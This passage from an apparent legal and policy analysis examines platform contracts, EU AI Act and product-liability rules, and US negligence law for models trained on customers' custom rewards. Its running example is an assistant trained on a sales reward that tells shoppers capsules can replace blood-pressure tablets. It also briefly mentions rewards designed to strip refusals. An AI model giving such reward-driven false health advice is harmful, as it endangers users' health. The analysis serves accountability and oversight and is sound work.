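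Whether a customer leaves also depends on why its reward is bad. Someone who wants a model for fraud will go elsewhere after a failed test, so the objection is largely right about that customer. The supplement shop may not have noticed that its reward favours a lie. Most shopkeepers would want to fix the reward if the platform showed them an answer telling a shopper to give up blood-pressure tablets, if only to avoid being sued. A few might decide that the sales were worth the risk, but they could no longer claim that they hadn't known about the problem.

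## What the contracts say about responsibility

Before the supplement shop can train an assistant, it has to accept the platform's standard business terms. These terms set out which company must check the assistant's answers, which may switch it off and which pays if a shopper sues, and they assign most of this to the shop.

### Two contracts side by side

OpenAI's Services Agreement, published in May 2025, covers everything it sells to businesses, including its training service. OpenAI replaced the agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The sentences ConductAtlas quotes from the new version match the old one, so the old version is probably a good guide to the terms the shop accepted in early 2026.

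AWS sets out its rules in a general Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), and in Service Terms for particular products (AWS, 2026). It revises the Service Terms often, and the table draws on the 11 May version.

| | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rights in the trained model | A limited right to use OpenAI's services, without ownership | Exclusive use of a model trained on Bedrock |
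| Checking the answers | The customer alone must judge whether they are accurate and suitable | The customer is responsible for its content, which includes the answers |
| Grounds for suspension | A legal requirement, a broken rule or a credible risk of harm | A material breach, a security risk, possible fraud or possible liability for AWS or others |
| Most that either side can owe the other | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' payments for the service concerned |
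| Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover | Those about its applications or content | Those about its use of AWS, including disputes with its own users |
| Outsiders' claims that the platform must cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |

The limit in the fourth row does not apply to the indemnities in the last two rows. There is therefore no limit on what the shop may owe the platform under those indemnities, while the amount it can claim from the platform is usually limited.

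Google Cloud's terms seem similar. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, customers must defend Google against lawsuits over their data or applications, and Google can suspend a customer who does not correct a violation within 24 hours.

None of these customers clearly owns the trained model. OpenAI's customers own their questions and the model's answers, but the agreement doesn't give them ownership of the service. Under Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, only the customer who trains a hosted model from that catalogue can use the result, and they can delete it but not download it. *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, an unofficial copy of Google's terms with a Japanese translation, has a similar rule on sole access. Google claims no ownership of a customer's adapter, except for any part that contains Google's existing intellectual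 property.

Exclusive use gives the shop less than ownership would. AWS forbids customers to extract a model's parameters, so if a shopper's lawyers wanted an expert to examine the assistant itself, they would need Amazon's cooperation. A shop that had trained its assistant on Tinker could give them the file containing the parameters.

### Testing, forbidden uses and the reward

OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of answers for its own use. OpenAI's *Business terms* of November 2023 also said that customers should use human review as appropriate, but the 2025 agreement leaves this out. The shop can therefore choose its own test, and the contract does not require it to read any answers about medicines before launch.

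AWS's terms have much the same effect but work differently. They classify a model's answers as the customer's content, and the customer promises that its content will not break the law or AWS's policies. Between AWS and the shop, the claim that capsules can replace blood-pressure tablets therefore counts as the shop's own statement, even though nobody at the shop wrote it.

Both companies also have a clause on health. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any condition. AWS allows customers to use its AI services to support healthcare, but not as the sole basis for clinical decisions, and makes customers responsible for any liability from such uses. The shop did not intend to offer medical advice, but its assistant answers shoppers' questions about blood pressure, so either platform could argue that the shop had used the model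 for a purpose it was not sold for.

Neither OpenAI's agreement nor the AI section of AWS's Service Terms has a rule about what a customer may reward. OpenAI defines "Input" broadly enough to include an uploaded grader, which would make the customer responsible for the grader as well as for the questions the customer submits. The general prohibitions bar a customer from using the service or its content unlawfully and from bypassing OpenAI's safety measures, so a reward designed to remove a model's refusals would probably break the agreement as soon as training began.

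The sales reward is less clearly a breach of the agreement, because seeking more sales is lawful and nothing in the shop's grader explicitly rewards lies. The shop would most clearly break the agreement later, when the assistant made a false health claim to a real shopper, and by then OpenAI would have lost its best chance to prevent the harm.

These contracts come closest to addressing reward models in rules that protect the platforms' own business. OpenAI bars customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, but exempts models that classify data if the customer keeps them to itself. A small reward model that sorts replies into good and bad would probably qualify. AWS similarly bars customers from generating content to train other models, unless the service allows it. These clauses restrict where a reward model's training data may come from, but not what the reward model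 favours.

Open-weight licences can reach further in one respect. Thinking Machines' ban on false public-health claims still applies to Inkling after download, so it might cover the assistant's claim about tablets even after the shop stopped using Tinker. However, the ban covers only the claim itself, not the reward that led to it.

### Permission to look, and power to stop

A platform could be technically able to read a customer's training data but lack contractual permission to do so. Under its terms, OpenAI may use customers' content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The last two purposes would easily cover checking a sample of the assistant's training answers for dangerous medical claims.

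AWS promises its customers more privacy. It will access their content only as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law, and it makes the same promise about models customised on Bedrock. A separate clause permits automated abuse detection on Bedrock. AWS could argue that testing a finished model for safety is part of providing the service, but a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on that argument.

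AWS wrote this promise and can change it, which makes it less of an obstacle. The Customer Agreement allows AWS to post a new version at any time and makes customers responsible for checking the website. Some customers would object to a clause permitting safety tests, but AWS would not have to negotiate with each of them.

AWS also has an underused power over private rewards. When AWS reasonably asks, customers must provide information about their content, including copies of "client-side applications", to verify that they are following the rules. If AWS suspected that the shop's assistant was making false health claims, it could plausibly demand an explanation of the scoring code, and perhaps the code itself, even if it ran on the shop's own computers. The clause seems better suited to an investigation than to routine checks of every customer.

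SaaSGuard (2026), which grades companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Google log a customer's prompts for review once its automated tools have detected a possible violation. As with AWS's classifiers, this safeguard depends largely on whether the tools flag a polite falsehood about capsules.

Once a platform knows about the false claim, its contract gives it ample power to act. OpenAI can suspend a customer whose use creates a "credible risk of harm", without notice if necessary. AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, if the use could make AWS or someone else liable. These clauses, like Thinking Machines' right to monitor its customers, permit action but don't require it, so a platform that reads a complaint and does nothing has not broken its contract with the shop.

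OpenAI has made one promise that might make its safety testing a contractual duty. It warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, which includes its public guides, and its fine-tuning guide describes the 13-category safety test. If OpenAI had skipped that test on the shop's assistant, the shop could argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The claim would rarely be worth much, because the shop could usually recover no more than a year's payments, and OpenAI is free to rewrite its guides. AWS gives no such warranty and provides its services "as is".

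Confidentiality can also delay a warning. OpenAI promises not to disclose customers' content to outsiders except in limited cases, such as when the law requires it. The agreement also lets OpenAI share information about content that breaks its rules if doing so would protect other people, but only after it has suspended or terminated the customer's access. OpenAI would apparently have to cut off the shop's access before volunteering the conversations to a health regulator.

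Termination can also put evidence at risk. OpenAI deletes a former customer's content within 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise or the customer has agreed otherwise. It may keep content that broke its rules. AWS normally leaves content in place for 30 days after an account ends, but doesn't promise to do so if it terminated the account for cause. If a shopper fell ill a few months later, the training answers and their scores might no longer exist.

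The developer of the base model usually learns even less. AWS may tell an outside developer about a customer's use of that developer's model, but may not share the customer's content. Microsoft may pass on contact details and how much the customer uses the model, but not the prompts or answers. Qwen's developers could conceivably learn that a supplement shop was using their model without finding out that the assistant was recommending capsules in place of tablets.

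### What the platforms' indemnities cover

OpenAI, AWS and Google Cloud indemnify customers for their models' answers only against intellectual property claims. Google Cloud describes its indemnity as covering third-party intellectual property claims, such as copyright infringement, against customers who use AI responsibly. These indemnities would help a shop if a publisher accused its AI assistant of copying a health book, but not if the assistant's answers made somebody ill.

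Even this protection can shrink when the customer has trained the model, and the details differ.

| Platform | How training affects cover for the model's answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lost if the customer had no right to use its training files to generate the answer |
| AWS | Lost if the infringement would not have happened without the customisation |
| Google Cloud | Lost if the customer had no right to the data used for customisation |

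The entry for Google comes from Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, an unofficial collection of contract clauses. Google Cloud's official list of indemnified services includes generally available versions of Gemini on its Vertex AI platform.

The first and third rules concern the customer's data, whereas AWS's concerns the effect of training. This difference matters for custom rewards. Suppose the shop's sales reward favours answers in the style of a bestselling diet book that the base model had partly memorised, and the assistant begins to reproduce whole passages. If the shop has every right to use its old chats, OpenAI's rule on training files would not remove the cover. AWS could still refuse to pay because the copying would not have happened without the reward.

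AWS names Nova Forge models in its list of covered models, and ConductAtlas (2026) found them still listed in August. The list does not include other developers' models on Bedrock, such as Qwen's. A customer can also lose cover by failing to enable the filters AWS makes available, so a company that never turned on Guardrails might not be covered.

A second indemnity from OpenAI covers claims that its services themselves infringe someone's rights. In 2023 it excluded "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 agreement mentions only modification. When a customer supplies the reward and OpenAI's machines change the parameters, either could be said to have modified the model. OpenAI would presumably say the customer had. The customer could reply that it never touched the model and that OpenAI designed and ran the process. The same disagreement will matter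 far more in claims about injuries.

Customers get less protection for services still in testing. OpenAI excludes these services from its indemnities and disclaims all liability for them, and AWS limits its total liability for a test version to what the customer paid for it in the preceding 12 months.

### When a shopper sues

Suppose the shop trained a Qwen model on Bedrock. A shopper stops taking blood-pressure tablets on the assistant's advice, has a stroke, and sues the shop, AWS and Qwen's developer. The court awards $600,000 and orders the shop to pay half, AWS a third and the developer a sixth, a split chosen only for illustration. Each pays only its own share, and the figures leave out legal fees.

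AWS can then rely on its contract, in which the shop agreed to cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims about the shop's use of the service, as far as the law allows. The final cost to each company depends on whether the shop can pay.

| | Court's order | After the indemnity, if the shop can pay | After the indemnity, if the shop has only $350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $300,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 |
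| AWS | $200,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Qwen's developer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The shopper receives $600,000 in every case, provided the shop pays the shopper before it reimburses AWS. In the last column, the shop is bankrupt and AWS bears most of its own share despite the indemnity. An indemnity from a small business is worth only as much as the business and its insurance can pay, so a platform that relies on such indemnities still has a financial reason to prevent harm.

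The developer's position is less certain. The shop's indemnity also extends to AWS's "licensors", so a developer that licensed its model to AWS might try to use the indemnity to recover the remaining $100,000. The developer may also have its own terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* collects the agreements customers accept to use other companies' models. Open-weight licences vary. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models, disclaims the developer's liability to users but does not generally require users to cover claims by third parties.

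The shop might want to recover some of the cost from AWS, perhaps because AWS's documentation never warned that a sales reward could weaken the model's medical caution. But the contract limits AWS's liability. If the shop had paid AWS $4,000 for the service over the past year, it could normally recover no more than $4,000, and nothing for lost sales, even though it could owe AWS up to $200,000.

Smaller clauses add to the shop's costs. Lawyers for the shopper would probably demand training records from Amazon, and the shop would have to pay for the time AWS's staff spent responding, at AWS's hourly rates. In return, a company that pays under these indemnities also controls the defence, so the supplement shop could in principle end up choosing Amazon's lawyers.

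These contracts do not bind the shopper, because a contract generally creates obligations only for those who agree to it. OpenAI's agreement, for instance, requires private arbitration, rules out class actions and caps damages. Its definition of "end user" covers anyone who uses a customer's application, which would include shoppers, but a shopper who has never seen the definition has not agreed to those terms. The shopper can go to court and claim the full loss from any of the three companies that the law holds responsible.

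The shop may have website terms, and it could argue that they limit a claim by a shopper who clicked to accept them. The shopper's father, who received the capsules as a present, did not accept any terms. The law also restricts how far a business can disclaim responsibility for injuries.

The shopper is not a party to the contract, and OpenAI's agreement gives third parties no rights, so the shopper could not sue OpenAI for breaking its promise that the service would match the documentation. The contract could still serve as evidence. If a platform had reserved the power to suspend dangerous uses and had ignored a complaint about the assistant, the shopper's lawyers would cite that power to show that the platform could have acted. Whether it should have acted would depend on the general law.

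### Two readings of the terms

The platforms have a reasonable case for these terms. The shop chose the reward, knows what it sells and decides where the assistant will appear. It can ask the assistant about blood pressure before launch, which takes minutes and requires no understanding of how the model works. It also keeps the profits from the extra sales. A platform that earns $27 from a training run could hardly accept unlimited responsibility for how the customer uses the result. If it did, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the careless ones.

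On the opposite reading, the terms place responsibility on the party least able to carry it. The shop did not see the base model's training data and cannot know how firmly the model learned to be careful about medicines. The contracts also limit its ability to find out, since OpenAI prohibits attempts to discover a model's underlying components and AWS prohibits deriving a model's parameters. The shop can test the model's answers, but any test a small business could afford could miss a fault that is rare or appears only after a particular cue.

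The shop also has no real chance to negotiate. It accepts the terms with a click and must then keep up with changes to them. ConductAtlas has recorded 26 versions of AWS's Service Terms, the latest from October 2026.

A buyer with more bargaining power can get different terms. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved a government version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. This version removes the customer's obligation to indemnify OpenAI. The limit on liability no longer applies to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence, and OpenAI can suspend the service only in an emergency or if the law requires it. The indemnity is absent partly because federal law generally prevents agencies from promising to cover another party's losses without limit, but OpenAI was evidently willing to do business without it.

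The government version kept the testing clause word for word, so federal agencies are still solely responsible for checking whether answers are accurate and suitable for their use. A contract can therefore make the customer responsible for testing without also making it pay for everything that goes wrong. It is fair to expect the shop to ask its assistant about blood pressure, because the shop is well placed to do so. It is much harder to justify making the shop reimburse a platform for the platform's own carelessness, such as ignoring a complaint or failing to run a test it had advertised. The standard indemnities make no explicit exception for such cases, though a court might refuse to enforce them that far.

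## European Union law: when the customer becomes responsible for the model

Two European Union laws can place duties on the platform and the supplement shop regardless of their contract. The AI Act, in force since 2024, sets out what companies must do when they offer a model or a product built on one. The Product Liability Directive, adopted the same year, determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Both laws can shift responsibility to a customer that changes a model, but the tests differ, so the shop may be responsible under one law but not the other.

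### The duties of a model's provider

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. Qwen is a model, while the shop's assistant, with its chat window and instructions, is a system built on it. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name.

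The European Commission lists the main duties of a model's provider, who must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to models under free and open-source licences. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could do harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

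Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that this year's changes to the Act did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

These duties would do little to protect a shopper with high blood pressure from one shop's bad advice. The ordinary duties mostly concern documents, and the tests for systemic risk are designed to find much larger dangers.

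### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

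One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be a third of that, or 5 × 10^22. Customers often can't find out or estimate the original figure. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

Suppose a customer trains a model on 10,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each and 2,000 tokens in an answer. The model uses 30 billion parameters for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, which makes eight in total:

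10,000 × 16 × 2,000 × 30 billion × 8 ≈ 7.7 × 10^19 operations

This is a substantial job for a small business, but the lower line is about 430 times as high and the higher one about 43,000 times. The supplement shop's $27 run on Tinker would take about 9 × 10^17 operations. At the same price per operation, the shop would need to spend nearly $1 million to reach the lower line.

The gap may be even wider. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. If that excludes generating the answers, the larger job falls to 5.8 × 10^19 operations, about 1/580 of the lower threshold. Computation used to train a reward model doesn't count, so a customer could use far more computation on its reward model than on tuning the language model without getting any closer to the threshold, even though the reward determines what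 the language model learns.

The guidelines also don't specify whether a customer has to add up successive training runs, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick advises customers to keep a running total.

Even a customer that became responsible for the model would have limited duties. It would have to document only its own modification, including the new training data. An annex to the Act requires a model's technical documentation to state what the model is designed to optimise for, so the shop would have to record that it had rewarded sales. Unless the original model had systemic risk, the shop would not have to test whether the assistant told people to stop taking their tablets.

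### Does computing power track risk?

The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It set the threshold relative to the original model so that businesses modifying small models would not face a stricter rule, and it accepts that few modifications cross the threshold today. These reasons make sense for deciding who should write new documentation, but they are much weaker grounds for assuming that a small training run is safe, because experiments have shown that short runs can change a model's behaviour considerably.

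The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published a study by outside experts on how to measure such changes directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing the original and the modified model on a wide range of tasks and giving each a score in four areas of ability. The distance between the models is the sum of the differences:

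distance = Σ |original score − modified score|

This method would probably miss what happened at the shop. An assistant that has learned to recommend capsules instead of tablets may still know as much medicine and reason as well as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

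Their second method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both models answer 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. The original gets 900 right. The shop's version gives the same answers except on five questions about replacing medicines, which it now gets wrong. The observed agreement is 0.995 and the chance agreement is 0.816, so the similarity is about 0.97, where 1 means identical, even though the models disagree on all five questions that matter to the shopper. The method can find a change like this if the tester knows which field to pick questions from.

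Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indicators that are easier to measure, including computing power, the amount of data and the cost of the modification. They conclude that nobody should rely on these unless experiments show that they predict changes in behaviour. Training methods differ in how much they change a model per operation, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. If caution about medicines is also much easier to remove than to add, a threshold based on computing power will be least reliable at detecting the kind of damage that a careless reward does.

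### Who is responsible below the line

Almost every customer with a custom reward falls below the threshold, and the guidelines don't say who then has the provider's duties for the modified model. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though somebody else made the change. It thinks there is probably an exception if the customer puts the modified model on the market under its own name. The Act does not require customers to tell the original provider what they have changed, so Orrick advises providers to include a disclosure requirement in their contracts, along with audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and an indemnity for fines.

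When a company trains its own model for a customer, the result is plausibly still the company's model. The guidelines treat later development by or on behalf of the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout. A footnote adds that when a customer trains a model through a provider's online service, control over the parameters may help to decide who modified it. Amazon runs the training of Nova on Bedrock and keeps the parameters, so there is a good case that the trained version is still Amazon's model.

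Orrick's reading is harder to accept for Qwen, whose developer may not know that the shop exists and can hardly document an assistant it has never seen. The developer also cannot easily follow Orrick's advice, because a licence with many restrictions may no longer count as free and open-source under the Act. A narrower reading fits the guidelines better, in which Qwen's developer remains responsible for the model it released and nobody has a provider's duties for the shop's changes.

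| Where the shop trains | Who controls the parameters | Who has a provider's duties for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nova on Bedrock | Amazon | Probably Amazon |
| Qwen on Bedrock | Amazon | Qwen's developer on Orrick's reading, perhaps nobody |
| Qwen on Tinker, then downloaded | Thinking Machines, then the shop | Qwen's developer on Orrick's reading, perhaps nobody |

A platform that did not make the model has no general duty under the Act merely because it ran the training. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions a model from another company and places it on the market is its provider, and a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains its provider. Both examples favour the platform. Amazon's control over a trained Qwen model might support an argument that Amazon was the modifier, but the training would still fall far below the threshold.

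### Article 25: a new purpose can make the customer a provider

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, regardless of computing power. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, arrange human oversight, show that the system is accurate and robust, and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

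Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that is not already high-risk, or if it substantially modifies one that is. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation research centre CERRE, illustrates the first route with a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a recruiting tool, which reads job applications and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because of the tool's purpose, even if it never changes a parameter.

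If the supplement shop trained a second model to rank job applicants, with a reward based on its past hiring, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and be subject to the strict rules. The sales assistant endangers shoppers' health, but those rules do not cover it because selling supplements is not on the list of high-risk uses. It might become high-risk if the shop promoted it as a tool for treating high blood pressure, since it could then count as a medical device.

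In CERRE's second example, a retailer buys a high-risk recruiting system. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, adds their attendance and performance data, and has it analyse videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

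CERRE is less sure about a retailer that only changes the weights in the candidates' scores through the vendor's own settings. Changing a custom reward raises a similar difficulty. A new weight for "years without a career break" could disadvantage many mothers, although the purpose and most of the software would stay the same. CERRE notes that a vendor can choose how many future changes its assessment covers, which affects how often its customers need a new assessment. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set reliable limits in advance on how fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt one will exist soon. A vendor could therefore list "customer training" as a planned change without being able to predict its effects.

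The law is also unclear about ordinary office use. CERRE asks whether a company becomes a provider when its recruiters use a general assistant to summarise and compare applications but still rank the candidates themselves. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, and favours leaving routine updates outside the rules. Companies including Microsoft, which runs a training platform, gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE says it works independently of them.

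### What the 2026 amendments mean for platforms

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It delays the high-risk rules, including Article 25, until 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems that reach the market before these dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The shop could launch its recruiting tool next year and stay outside the rules for some time, though retraining it on a new reward might end the exemption.

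The Omnibus also sets out how the original provider of a system must help a customer that takes over as provider. The original provider must supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Another paragraph of Article 25 comes closest to imposing a duty on training platforms. Anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or process for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Act's preamble mentions model training and retraining among these services. The Omnibus added models to the list of supplies and made breaches punishable. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had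 reported much the same during the negotiations. The highest fine for a large company is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is greater.

From December 2027, a platform that trains the shop's recruiting tool would therefore need such an agreement. It would have no similar duty for the sales assistant, and even for the recruiting tool it would not have to examine the reward or refuse a bad one. The exemption for makers of free and open-source tools does not cover developers of open-weight general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require Qwen's developer to have a written agreement with every business that builds a high-risk system on its model, including businesses it does not know about.

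CERRE also asked whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses must still make these agreements. The paragraph on suppliers in the final text has no exception for those that do, so the uncertainty remains. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with product law, but none for guidance on Article 25.

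### What the Act requires of the sales assistant

The shop is probably the provider of its assistant as a system, because it had the assistant built and runs it under its own name. The shop must tell shoppers that they are talking to an AI, a rule that applies from 2 August 2026 according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). It must also help its staff learn about AI. The shop could meet both requirements even if its assistant recommended capsules in place of tablets.

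The Act's ban on manipulation might apply more broadly. It prohibits systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause them significant harm. A false claim that leads a shopper to give up heart medicine fits most of this description. The shop would argue that it did not purposefully deceive anyone, because it rewarded sales and the assistant learned to make the false claim during training. That argument would be much weaker if the shop kept the assistant running after a complaint.

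The Omnibus treats sexual images of real people made without their consent differently. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not market a system whose training or design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has reasonable safeguards. This rule applies even if the company never intended the images. Parliament and the Council did not write a similar rule about dangerous health advice.

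### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive gives an injured shopper a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. The Commission's guidelines, including the one-third rule, do not apply to liability law. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software now clearly counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet.

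The shop is probably a manufacturer too. The directive's definition covers companies that have a product made and put their name on it, as well as those that develop one for their own use. The base model would be a component of the assistant, and the model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, including in uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A supplement shop can easily foresee questions about medicines. But according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held under the older directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The shop could argue that its assistant's false claim is also information.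 The shopper could reply that an assistant exists to produce answers, so dangerous answers are a malfunction of the software. The shopper seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with damage to private property and data. The shopper's father could claim even though he bought nothing, if he could show that the assistant's defect caused his injury. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a shopper who overpaid because the assistant invented a deadline would get nothing under it.

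Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules help less if the platform has already deleted the training answers and their scores.

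A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability to an injured person by contract, so the shop's website terms would not protect it. Indemnities between companies still work, but anyone liable for the same harm may have to pay the full amount before recovering money from the others. Suppose a court awards the shopper €600,000, with the losses split as in the earlier contract example: half to the shop, a third to AWS and a sixth to Qwen's developer. The shopper could collect the full €600,000 from AWS. The shop would then owe AWS €500,000: its own €300,000 share plus, under the indemnity, AWS's €200,000 share. If the shop had only €350,000 and the developer paid its €100,000, AWS would be left €150,000 short. If the developer paid nothing, AWS would be €250,000 short, which is more than its own share.

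### Is training on the maker's own platform outside its control?

A company that substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control", and then puts it on the market or into use, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A modification is substantial if product-safety law classifies it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk. Training a cautious model with a reward for recommending false cures could meet this test, even if the training run is very short.

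The directive's definition of control matters most when the shop trains Nova on Bedrock. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, or if it authorises or consents to a modification by someone else. Amazon sells the training, runs it on its own machines and keeps the result, so on a plain reading the modification is within Amazon's control.

Amazon would answer that it agreed to training in general, not to a reward for false cures that it had never seen. The preamble gives this some support, because it says that a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of another company's component merely by making the addition technically possible. But Amazon does far more than make the addition possible, since it calculates and applies every update. It would be odd if Amazon were treated as not controlling its own training run because it chose not to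 look at the reward.

If the training was within Amazon's control, Amazon could not escape liability by arguing that Nova was safe when it first reached the market. It could still argue that a component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The shop's reward looks very much like an instruction. The shopper could respond that Amazon knew customers would train Nova on careless rewards, and that a model which loses its medical caution so easily was defective from the start. The shop would probably be liable either way, so this would mainly affect whether the shopper could also claim against a company with more money.

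The position changes if the shop trains Qwen on Tinker. Qwen's developer licensed modifications but took no part in the shop's training and cannot update the shop's copy, so a court would probably find the modification outside the developer's control. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that publishes models to attract business may not qualify.

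Thinking Machines could still be liable as the manufacturer of a component, because its computers produced the adapter. It would argue that it only rented out computing power and that all the instructions came from the shop's program. That defence is stronger for Tinker than for Bedrock, where Amazon runs the whole training loop. The directive could therefore apply to a platform that has no duties under the AI Act, though a platform that leaves more decisions to its customers may be safer from claims.

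The 1985 directive still governs products on the market by 9 December 2026, though lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. An assistant that the shop launched in November would fall under that directive, at least until the shop substantially retrained it.

### Claims under national law

An injured person can also sue for negligence under the law of a member state. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because the member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree. Negligence claims therefore still depend on national rules, which differ between countries.

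In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled in a case about Google's AI summaries, the answers that appear above the links in its search results. Google makes the model, runs it and shows the answers to the public, so the case could not settle how to divide responsibility between a platform and a customer with its own reward model. If the supplement shop published a false answer, a claim based on that publication would fall first on the shop, because the answer would appear on its website under its name.

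## United States law: negligence, product liability and state AI statutes

The United States has no general federal statute on who pays when an AI model causes harm. A shopper injured by the sales assistant would have to rely mostly on negligence and product liability, which are largely state law and vary from state to state. Several states have also passed AI statutes, but these mainly concern catastrophes or decisions about people's jobs, loans and homes.

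### Negligence

Someone suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury that the law compensates. The supplement shop would struggle to deny that it owed a duty, because it gave shoppers the assistant and could foresee that they would ask about medicines.

The platform's better argument is that the reward was the shop's doing. American law doesn't usually require a company to protect strangers from what somebody else does, though it does require care in the company's own activities. The shopper would answer that the platform carried out the training itself and was paid for it.

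Florida's test for a duty of care gives the shopper some support. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a duty arises when an activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Amazon is more likely to owe a duty under this test than Thinking Machines, which loses control of the risk once the shop downloads its assistant.

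Even a company with a duty only has to take reasonable precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

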